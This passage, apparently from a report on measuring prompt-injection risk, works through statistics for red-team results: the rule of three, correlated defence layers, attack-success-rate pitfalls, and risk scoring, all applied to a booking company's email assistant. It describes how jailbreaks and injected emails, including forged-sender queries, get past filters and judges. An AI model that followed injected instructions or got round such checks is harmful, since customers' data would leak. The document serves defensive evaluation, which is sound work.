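Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

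p ≈ 3 / n

If a test of n attempts produces no successes, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the true success rate at about 3/n. If the rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. No successes there gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. With no successes in 2,100 trials, the bound falls to 0.14%.

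The true rate of compromise may be far below the upper bound. Ten test emails with no compromise give a bound of about 26%, whether the assistant is excellent or mediocre at resisting attacks. Drug regulators require the same rule when a side effect never appears in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are.

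According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on the browser agent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3% for similar scenarios and an attacker like the one Anthropic used.

The bound also depends on the trials being independent, and test emails rarely are. If the company wrote 52 templates and made ten versions of each, an assistant that resists one version will probably resist the other nine. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 emails count as about 274 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.1%. Kaur calls this correction approximate, but more clustering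 always makes a clean result less informative.

The company should also ask whether it would have noticed a successful attack. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. A tester who reads only the assistant's replies could miss a record leaked through a web address or a second email.

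Finally, the bound applies only to the kind of attack tested. A static test in which every attack fails therefore does not limit the success rate of emails that an attacker rewrites for this particular assistant.

### Clean results for rare failures

The company had reached a probability of 80% that its assistant has the weakness, after a successful attack on a similar system. To update that figure, it needs the likelihood ratio of n clean trials:

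likelihood ratio = [(1 − rate if weak) / (1 − rate if sound)]ⁿ

Kaur compares an unacceptable rate with half that rate because safety reports often claim a 50% improvement. The table applies this comparison to the 520 emails, starting from 80%. The rates are illustrative.

| Success rate per email if weak | Success rate per email if sound | Likelihood ratio | New probability of the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
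| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 75.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 79.6% |

In the first row, a weak assistant would leak about five times on average in 520 emails, so a clean result would be unlikely and is strong evidence against the weakness. In the last row, a weak assistant would leak about 0.05 times on average and a sound one about 0.03 times. Both would almost certainly pass, so the ratio is close to 1 and the company learns almost nothing from a clean result.

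Larger tests help, but a failure that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many trials. Kaur calculates that changing the odds tenfold takes 458 clean trials in the first row, 4,602 in the second and 46,049 in the third. A travel company could run 458 trials but probably not 46,049.

A single successful attack can be weaker evidence than a clean result, in which no attack succeeds. If weak assistants leak about five times in 520 emails and sound ones two or three times, one leak is evidence that the assistant is sound. Kaur finds that with 520 trials, a clean result is the stronger evidence when the weak system's attack success rate is above about 0.13%, and a single success is stronger below that. Besides informing estimates of how often attacks work, a success that testers can repeat shows that the attack is possible, which no number of clean trials can rule out.

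### One campaign as one trial

In an adaptive test, each email depends on how the last one failed, so a hundred emails from one tester aren't a hundred independent trials. Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. A second trial needs a different tester, or a different random seed for an automated attacker, and can't use anything from the first.

If the only trial is a campaign in which no attack succeeds, the exact equation behind the rule of three gives an upper bound of 95% on the success rate, which is nearly useless as a limit. The result can still be informative through its likelihood ratio, which compares how often such a campaign fails against weak systems with how often it fails against sound ones.

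Suppose the testers succeed against 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones. They fail against 10% of weak systems and 90% of sound ones, so a clean campaign has a likelihood ratio of 10/90, or 1/9. The odds that the company's system is weak fall from 4:1 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%.

Other testers might also succeed against 90% of weak systems, but against 85% of sound ones. A clean campaign by them has a ratio of 10/15, or 2/3, so the odds fall only to 8:3, a probability of about 73%. When these testers fail, the cause is almost as likely to be bad luck as a good defence. Both pairs of rates are illustrative and come from Kaur, who uses them to argue that a high attack success rate alone doesn't make a test informative.

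If the other two factors in the company's earlier estimate stay the same, the first result lowers the yearly likelihood of a leak from 12% to about 4.6%, and the second lowers it to about 11%.

Testers who beat most sound systems can still be useful if they hardly ever miss a weak one, because their failure is then strong evidence that a system is sound. If they beat 99% of weak systems and 85% of sound ones, a clean campaign has a ratio of 1 / 15 and the probability falls to 21%, lower than after the first campaign.

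To find out how often a campaign beats weak systems, testers can run it against a system with a known weakness, which Kaur calls a positive control. Laboratories often build such systems but rarely publish the results. The booking company could use a copy of its assistant with a deliberate flaw. A few runs would give only a rough estimate. If the campaign succeeded in nine out of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be about 56% to 99.7%. If the rate for sound systems stayed at 10%, the company's new probability could be from about 1% to 66%.

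The rate for sound systems is harder to measure because it requires first knowing that a system is sound. Kaur suggests using an upper limit where no estimate exists. This is cautious for a clean campaign, since a higher assumed rate makes the result less reassuring.

A second clean campaign of the first kind would lower the probability from 31% to about 5% if the two campaigns are independent. Two teams that learned from the same papers may overlook the same attack, and the second result would then lower the probability by less.

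### When attack success rates are comparable

A success rate depends on both the system and how testers count, but the calculations so far treat it as a property of the system alone. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and the test must measure those quantities accurately.

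Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%, violated the first condition. The method with the 89% rate collected 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one for judging, while the other produced one answer per request. If each try had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent tries would succeed 98% of the time, so the higher rate may be due more to the number of tries than to a better method.

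To test how much repetition alone can achieve, researchers sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak. They used a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

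The success rate in the Gray Swan competition depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, which gave 3.2%. But participants submitted only their more promising attempts for a verdict, about a quarter of the total, and dividing the same successes by those submissions gives 12.8%. Counting by scenario also changes how models compare. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and participants broke it in all 37 scenarios. Gemini's rate is therefore 17 times Claude's when counted by attempt, but less than three times when counted by scenario.

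The second condition, accurate measurement, fails when the test cases don't match the claim. Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged that only one would clearly break those rules if a model answered it.

Measurement can also fail because the judge makes mistakes. Testers often use a language model to decide whether an attack worked, and

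reported rate = true rate × share of successes recognised + (1 − true rate) × share of failures mistaken for successes

Suppose attacks on a system truly succeed half the time. If the judge counts 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures as successes, the reported rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the same judge reports a rate of 46% for a second system with the same true rate, although its accuracy is 80% on both systems. The reported rates differ only because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each system.

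The booking company can avoid most of this problem by planting fake customer records in the test database. Software can then search everything the assistant sends out for those records, so nobody has to judge whether a reply looks compromised. To compare its results with a vendor's figures, the company would still need to know how many tries each attacker had and what counted as one attack.

### From one attempt to two hundred

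An attacker needs only one success. If attempts are independent and each has probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Attacks on Opus 4.5 in the competition succeeded 0.5% of the time overall. At that rate, ten attempts give a 4.9% chance of at least one success, and 200 give 63%. A criminal who sends one email a day would reach 200 in less than seven months. Only malicious emails count towards n, so the company's thousands of ordinary customer messages don't raise the chance. Anthropic likewise calls a 1% attack success rate a "meaningful risk" when discussing its browser agent.

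Repeated attacks often succeed much less often than this formula predicts, as they did in the tests that Narisetty and colleagues cite. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the cumulative success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

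The most likely explanation is again that some targets are much harder to attack than others. Suppose one assistant in ten leaks in response to 5% of malicious emails and the other nine never leak. The average rate is still 0.5%. But 200 emails would almost certainly make the weak assistant leak, so an assistant picked at random has about a 10% chance of leaking, not 63%. As long as the attacker doesn't learn between attempts, using the average rate in the formula always overstates the chance when targets vary like this.

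The competition has signs of the same variation. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, about seven of the 37 scenarios would have had no successful attack, but 24 had none. Uneven effort across scenarios explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Dziemian and colleagues also report that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so participants as a group neither ran out of ideas nor became steadily more efficient. This pattern is consistent with independent attempts at a constant rate, but the totals combine many people and scenarios and could hide differences between them.

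Learning has the opposite effect. Successes against several models came faster for a while, and Dziemian and colleagues link some of these stretches to participants finding an attack they could reuse. The simulation template accounted for 63 of the successful attacks in the later collection, all from the same person. The first leak therefore changes the booking company's forecast, because an attacker who has found a working email can send it again, and the chance that the next one works is then far above 0.5%.

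Some attackers gain little from persistence. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attempts to jailbreak two Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. AI4I (2026), whose security lab built the attack software, reports that most successes came within the first one or two rewrites of a request. Fixed tricks such as ciphers and role-play succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts on each model. An attacker whose first few rewrites fail may therefore need a different method, though a person might think of one where this software didn't.

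The company could treat 63% as a rough central figure only if it had measured the 0.5% rate on its own assistant. If the rate comes from other systems, the range should include much lower values, because the company's assistant may be one of the resistant ones. The range should also include higher values to account for attackers who learn.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) estimates the success rate of repeated attacks without running thousands of attempts. It allows each harmful request to have its own chance of success and models the spread of those chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. It fits the curve to a limited number of attempts, then uses it to calculate the success rate for a much larger number. This avoids the error of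 giving every request the average rate, but the forecast depends heavily on how many requests the curve places near zero.

Testers can also get more information from each test case by estimating its chance of causing harm. Ordinary testing records only whether an attack worked, so a request with a 1-in-100 chance of causing harm and one with a 1-in-a-million chance will usually both pass. With an estimate for each request, testers can measure how quickly requests become rarer as the chance of harm rises. They can then extrapolate to larger numbers of requests using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

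*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used between 100 and 1,000 test requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Its method had an average error of 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 2.37 for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal curve. Even the better forecasts were therefore typically wrong by a factor of several. For forecasts over 10,000 requests, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 cut the error of the paper's method from 2.15 to 1.29 but hardly helped the simpler method, because its assumed curve had the wrong shape.

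*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a similar forecast on 309 requests with 25 paraphrases of each. It used 30% of the resulting 7,725 requests to predict the chance that at least one of the rest would exceed a given level of risk, and found the predictions reliable. If paraphrases of the same request were in both groups, the task was easier than predicting the effect of new requests.

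All these forecasts assume that future requests resemble the test requests. This assumption is more reasonable for ordinary users and for criminals who copy published emails than for attackers who write their own. The booking company could still use the idea with little extra effort by sending each test email 50 times instead of once. An email that works in two of the 50 runs would probably have looked harmless in a single run.

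### Filters that miss the same attacks

Companies often add a second defence when they don't trust the first. Suppose the booking company has two mail filters, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of attacks get past both. But if half of the attacks that get past the first filter also get past the second, 10% × 50% = 5% get through.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two defences that see the same input. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

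share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For the two mail filters, this is 1% + ρ × 9%, so a correlation of about 0.44 is enough to produce the 5%.

The error from assuming that layers fail independently grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which independent protections reduce the chance of failure from 1% to one in ten billion, which is the product of five 1% chances. If each layer after the first stopped only half of what reached it, the chance would be about one in 1,600.

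*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checks that approve or block an AI agent's actions before they run miss the same action. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, both judges would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases. Both missed the same 29 actions, or 5.2%, which is close to the 5% in the example of the two mail filters.

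A judge combined with fixed rules did much better than two judges. The rules were 174 text patterns that identify dangerous commands. On their own, they missed 13.4% of the actions. Combined with one of the judges, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% predicted for independent layers. By Yang's measure, two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge to between 1.8 and 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies gave no clear advantage.

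Yang doesn't claim that the rules and the judges are independent, because there were too few shared misses to establish it. The tests also didn't include attacks adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write a command that matches none of them. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions on a set of cloud-computing tasks that they didn't cover.

A layer's own miss rate is also a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. Yang added a set of cloud rules that cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but the judges would have stopped every additional action those rules caught. One judge's miss rate rose from 1.4% to 9.8% when referring an action to a person didn't count as stopping it. The booking company has no staff reviewing the assistant's work, so the higher figure would apply unless the software held back every referred action.

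Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven defences on two older open models, using 100 harmful requests and attackers who adapted to each defence. The requests that got past different defences overlapped substantially, but two separate runs of the same attack on an unprotected model overlapped about as much, with a correlation of 0.62. Some requests were easy to get answered whatever the defence, and these differences in difficulty explained 71% of the association between the defences, excluding the strongest one.

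That strongest defence, a model trained to recognise harmful requests and answers, provided nearly all the protection. Attacks on one of the open models succeeded 74% of the time without a defence and 3% of the time with this one. Five of the other six defences made no clear difference. A second type of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded against the strongest defence 19% of the time. A company that counted seven layers of defence would have had closer to one, and the strength of that layer would have depended on the attacker.

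Testing the layers one at a time also made the defences look stronger than they were. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks got past the combined defences than the separate tests predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend attacking the whole system as deployed. The separate tests also predicted that the combined defences would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the actual figure was 83%.

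For the booking company, a second AI filter would probably miss many of the same attacks as the first. A database rule that returns only the sender's own bookings is a better second defence, because the wording of an email can't change it. If the filter misses 10% of attacks and attackers can get around the rule 5% of the time, independent failures would let through 0.5%. But an email with a forged sender address and a polite question about "my booking" could get past both, since the filter would find nothing suspicious and the database would treat the forger as the customer. If 2% of attacks succeeded this way, the total would be about 2.5%, and most of the leaks would come from this shared weakness.

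## Overconfident scores and how to correct them

A company that multiplied the miss rates of its mail filter and its database rule would report that 0.5% of attacks get through, when a shared weakness makes the true figure 2.5%. The company would be overconfident, which means stating more certainty than the evidence allows. Overconfidence can make a score too low, as when a scorer calls an attack unlikely because a filter exists, or too high, as when a scorer calls an attack near-certain because a demonstration made the news.

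### How far scorers disagree

People given the same description of a flaw often score it differently. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four security problems each. About 70% rated a Google Chrome flaw as open to attack over a network, and 30% rated it as local. Nine months later, 59 of them scored two of the same problems again, and 68% changed the severity of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate.

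Official scores conflict as well. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) examined 43,997 flaws that both the NVD and the organisation issuing the CVE number had scored. The two scores differed for 26,931 of them, or 61%. Some conflicts are reasonable, because a protection that is on by default in one company's version of a program can make the same flaw harder to exploit there. Others came from thin descriptions, human error or ambiguous rules. Scorers can also agree and still be wrong. For one flaw, two analysts who had carried out the attack themselves concluded that it requires high privileges, a rating that none of the four organisations in the comparison had given.

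Before early 2025, 48% of the issuing organisations typically differed from the NVD on at least one part of the rating, compared with 16% since then. Flaws for which the NVD published no score of its own count as agreement, so part of the drop may only reflect the NVD scoring fewer flaws.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, reported better results with AIVSS. After eight raters worked through two practice examples, their answers led to the same severity band as the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. But they rated only the technical flaw and the agent's properties, not the evidence for an exploit or a mitigation.

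Mitigations may be harder to agree on. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating to 18 and differed by more than one level on only one. Most disagreements were over controls that the documentation described but the assessors could not confirm from the files. The booking company would have the same difficulty rating a filter it knows only from a vendor's brochure.

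### A smaller risk with a higher rating

Even raters who agree can rank risks wrongly if they use a risk matrix, a table that combines likelihood and severity ratings into one risk rating. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, possibly under 10%. A matrix can also rate the smaller of two risks higher.

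Suppose that in the booking company's matrix, a yearly likelihood above 50% counts as high, and so does a loss above €50,000. Two low ratings make a low risk, and one low and one high rating make a medium risk.

| Attack | Yearly likelihood | Loss if it succeeds | Matrix rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of a few bookings | 40% (low) | €40,000 (low) | Low | €16,000 |
| Leak of the whole database | 5% (low) | €70,000 (high) | Medium | €3,500 |

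The company would deal with the database leak first, even though the small leak costs more than four times as much on average. Such reversals are common when the most severe events are also the rarest. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in that situation, because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) looked for this problem in Canadian records of 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires, yet the matrix didn't reverse the order of its low and medium categories. A reversal appeared only after the researchers added invented infections that fitted the pattern of the real ones. They did confirm another of Cox's complaints, since the risks rated "low" differed by a factor of up to a thousand.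 They recommend using a matrix to inform decisions but not to drive them.

Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, would drop such rankings. He prefers a very simple numerical estimate, or an expert's open judgement, because a matrix makes subjective choices look objective. The booking company could easily follow his advice by multiplying its rough figures instead of their labels, as in the last column of the table.

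### Calibration and forecasts of AI progress

Numerical estimates can be overconfident too. An expert is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), a review of ways to question experts, reports that people asked for a range often make it too narrow.

Experience alone doesn't correct overconfidence. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) describes research in which experts were well calibrated only if they received consistent and detailed feedback on their errors. Expert bridge players get this feedback after every hand, but someone who scores attacks on AI systems may wait years for a result and may never learn of an undetected leak. Training can help, but *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) warns that it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

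*Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) asked security experts questions with known answers, such as how many new types of ransomware had appeared in the past year, and used their scores to weight their judgements about attacks. This identifies experts who overestimate what they know, though someone good at ransomware statistics may still be a poor judge of prompt injection. Murray and colleagues had no known answers to check against. They could compare their experts with one another, but they note that all of them might be far from the truth.

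Recent AI forecasts show that most of a field can err in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters, but his estimates were still too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by December 2027, and it appears to have solved one in September 2026.

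These forecasts were about what AI can do, not how often criminals use it. New abilities don't change behaviour immediately, and Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. But a likelihood score for the next twelve months is probably too low if it assumes attackers' tools will stay the same. Asking more people wouldn't necessarily have corrected the forecasts, because averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares.

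### Common errors in combining evidence

A scorer can also become overconfident by counting one exploit several times. The Zenity demonstration might reach the booking company as a research report, an ATLAS case study and a news story. If the company applied the earlier likelihood ratio of 4 to each, its estimate would rise from 50% to 98%, instead of 80%. The company can catch these repeats by recording which experiment each piece of evidence comes from.

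Crediting a control twice makes the estimated likelihood of a successful attack too low. Suppose testers attack an AI assistant with its mail filter switched on, and 10% of attacks succeed. That rate already reflects the filter's effect. A scorer who then cuts the rate by 80% because the company has a filter gets 2%.

People also mistake a lack of reported incidents for a lack of attacks. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared practitioners' votes on 20 risks with public incident records. Prompt injection ranked first in the votes but twelfth in the records, which omit any incident that victims didn't report. Poisoning of an agent's stored memory ranked fourth in the votes but sixteenth in the records, probably because the attack is too new to have produced many reported incidents.

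A year without reported leaks is stronger evidence that none happened if the company was likely to notice them. Suppose the company had estimated a 12% chance of a leak last year, and nobody reported one. If it had a 10% chance of noticing a leak, the chance that one happened falls to about 11%. If it had a 90% chance of noticing, it falls to about 1%.

A sound score can also go out of date when attackers change, just as a test result can when the system changes. Someone scoring an attack before cheap chatbots were available might have assumed that most criminals couldn't write a convincing email in the customer's language, and that assumption no longer holds.

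Finally, a single number can hide how uncertain an estimate is. Prompt injection's twelfth place is the middle of a range from fourth to eighteenth, so the records are consistent with almost any position outside the top three. The booking company's 12% estimate has a range from 1% to 45%. A manager who sees only the 12% can't tell that better information about attackers could change the decision.

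### Rules to set before the evidence arrives

One correction is to start from a base rate, the frequency of the event in similar cases, and adjust it for the details. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* notes that experts often focus on the specific condition in a question and ignore how common the event is overall. In the records that Jacobs and colleagues examined, nearly four in five flaws with public exploit code had no recorded attack.

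An old base rate can also mislead. Todd attributes many of his misses to placing his forecasts halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster trend afterwards. The faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too low. The company should therefore prefer recent rates and record which period they cover.

Scorers can also decide in advance what evidence would change the estimate, and by how much. Otherwise they can easily find reasons to accept welcome results and dismiss the rest. Lambros and Wilson did something similar when they tested whether other language models could sort their incidents better than the existing classifier. They fixed the measure and the winning margin before running any model, and none of the four models won. One was much better at recognising irrelevant incidents, so without the rule it would have been tempting to declare it the winner on that measure.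 Their test illustrates the practice but doesn't prove that it makes likelihood scores more accurate.

The booking company's rules might look like this, with illustrative numbers.

| Event | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| A different team breaks a similar assistant by a new method | Double the odds that the assistant has the weakness |
| Another report describes an exploit already counted | Leave those odds alone, but review the chance that someone tries |
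| Skilled testers fail against the assistant after beating a deliberately weakened copy | Divide the odds by up to 9, depending on how often they miss known flaws |
| The vendor changes the model, or the company adds a tool or changes the filter's settings | Withdraw credit from the affected tests until someone repeats them |
| Attempts appear in the mail logs | Raise the chance that someone tries, and score again within a week |
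| Six months pass without any of these events | Treat the score as expired and review it |

The six-month limit is a judgement, and a company whose vendor updates the model every few weeks may need a shorter one. Expiry dates also have the drawback that a new score may differ from the old one only by chance, since Wunder and colleagues found that people change their ratings without any new information. Reviewers should begin with the written reasons for the old score and record what has changed since.

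Raters should score separately before they discuss, because the first score mentioned can influence the others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, began with separate ratings, as SaferAI's method does. Scoring separately also preserves useful disagreements. If the two assessors of the 30 controls had worked together, the more confident one might have persuaded the other, and nobody would have noticed which controls lacked proof.

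Experts in the same study were asked to spread their probabilities over five levels of severity instead of choosing one, since a single choice hides their uncertainty. A scorer can show her uncertainty about likelihood by giving a range with a stated confidence. About nine in ten of her 90% ranges should contain the true value. Todd reviewed five formal forecasts and found that three fell within his ranges, but five forecasts are too few to judge his calibration.

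### Checking past estimates with the Brier score

The company can use the Brier score to check whether its scorers are improving. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

Leaks are too rare to provide much feedback, so the scorers should also forecast events that they can check within weeks. Suppose two of them made these forecasts last quarter.

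| Event | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newly published exploit works unchanged on the test copy | No | 95% | 60% |
| An email with hidden instructions arrives | Yes | 5% | 40% |
| Hired testers get past the filter within a week | Yes | 90% | 70% |
| The vendor replaces the model | No | 10% | 30% |

Ana's score is (0.95² + 0.95² + 0.1² + 0.1²) / 4 ≈ 0.46. Ben's is (0.6² + 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3²) / 4 ≈ 0.23. They leaned the same way on every question and were each right twice, but Ana's score is about twice as bad because she was much more confident when she was wrong. She would have scored 0.25, which is better, by answering 50% every time.

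Four forecasts are too few to judge either of them. With a longer record, the company could correct the estimates directly. If events that Ana calls 90% likely happen 70% of the time, it can read her 90% as 70%. EPSS's developers make a similar adjustment when they convert their model's raw output into a probability.

The Brier score is also a weak test for rare events. If 2% of systems leak in a year, a scorer who gives every system a 0% chance gets 0.0200, and one who correctly says 2% gets 0.0196. The scores barely differ, even though the first scorer called every leak impossible. A company that checked only forecasts of leaks might therefore reward people for ignoring the risk.

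### The cost of scoring everything high

Scoring every attack high to allow for this uncertainty makes the scores useless for setting priorities. If the booking company rates ten attacks "high" and has time to fix two, the scores don't help it choose which two. If it picked at random, it would have a 1 in 45 chance of picking the two worst.

Inflated scores also distort spending. With a potential loss of €200,000 and a 12% yearly likelihood, a control that halves the likelihood is worth up to €12,000 a year. If the company put the likelihood at 90%, it would pay up to €90,000 for the same control. It might also give up a useful assistant because of a risk it could have reduced cheaply. If the score stays high regardless of mitigations, staff can't use it to show that one has worked.

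Missing a real attack can do far more harm than wasting a week of work, which justifies acting at a lower probability but not reporting a higher one. The company could investigate any attack with a yearly likelihood above 5% and still record its best estimate as 12%.

### Four results for the email assistant

The four approaches gave the booking assistant very different results, with very different degrees of confidence.

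| Approach | Result before any new restriction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scales | 8.5 out of 10 (High) in AIVSS, with a public exploit and no mitigation | A single figure with no range |
| Forecasts from attack records | No score, because the assistant has no CVE number | Tested accuracy for numbered software flaws, but none for this assistant |
| Probability model | 12% chance of a leak within a year, from modestly skilled attackers | A range from 1% to 45% |
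| Decisions without an estimate | Too many powers under Meta's Rule of Two; a deadline from three days to the normal repair schedule under SSVC | Success assumed for planning, with no date |

The AIVSS score of 8.5 and the probability model's estimate of 12% don't contradict each other, because AIVSS measures severity and the model measures likelihood. The 8.5 looks more precise, but it depends on judgements that are just as debatable. The model's range is wide because it includes uncertainty that the AIVSS score leaves out, so the range is no reason to trust the model less.

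The approaches differ most in how they handle the likelihood that someone will attempt an attack. AIVSS treats a public demonstration almost the same as active attacks. In the probability model, the chance that a modestly skilled attacker tries within a year is only 30%. Meta's rule doesn't use this likelihood. Attack records would be the best evidence of how likely an attempt is, but they hardly cover prompt injection.

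AIVSS, the probability model and SSVC all treat the assistant as exposed, but they rely on much the same public demonstrations. Their agreement is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three.
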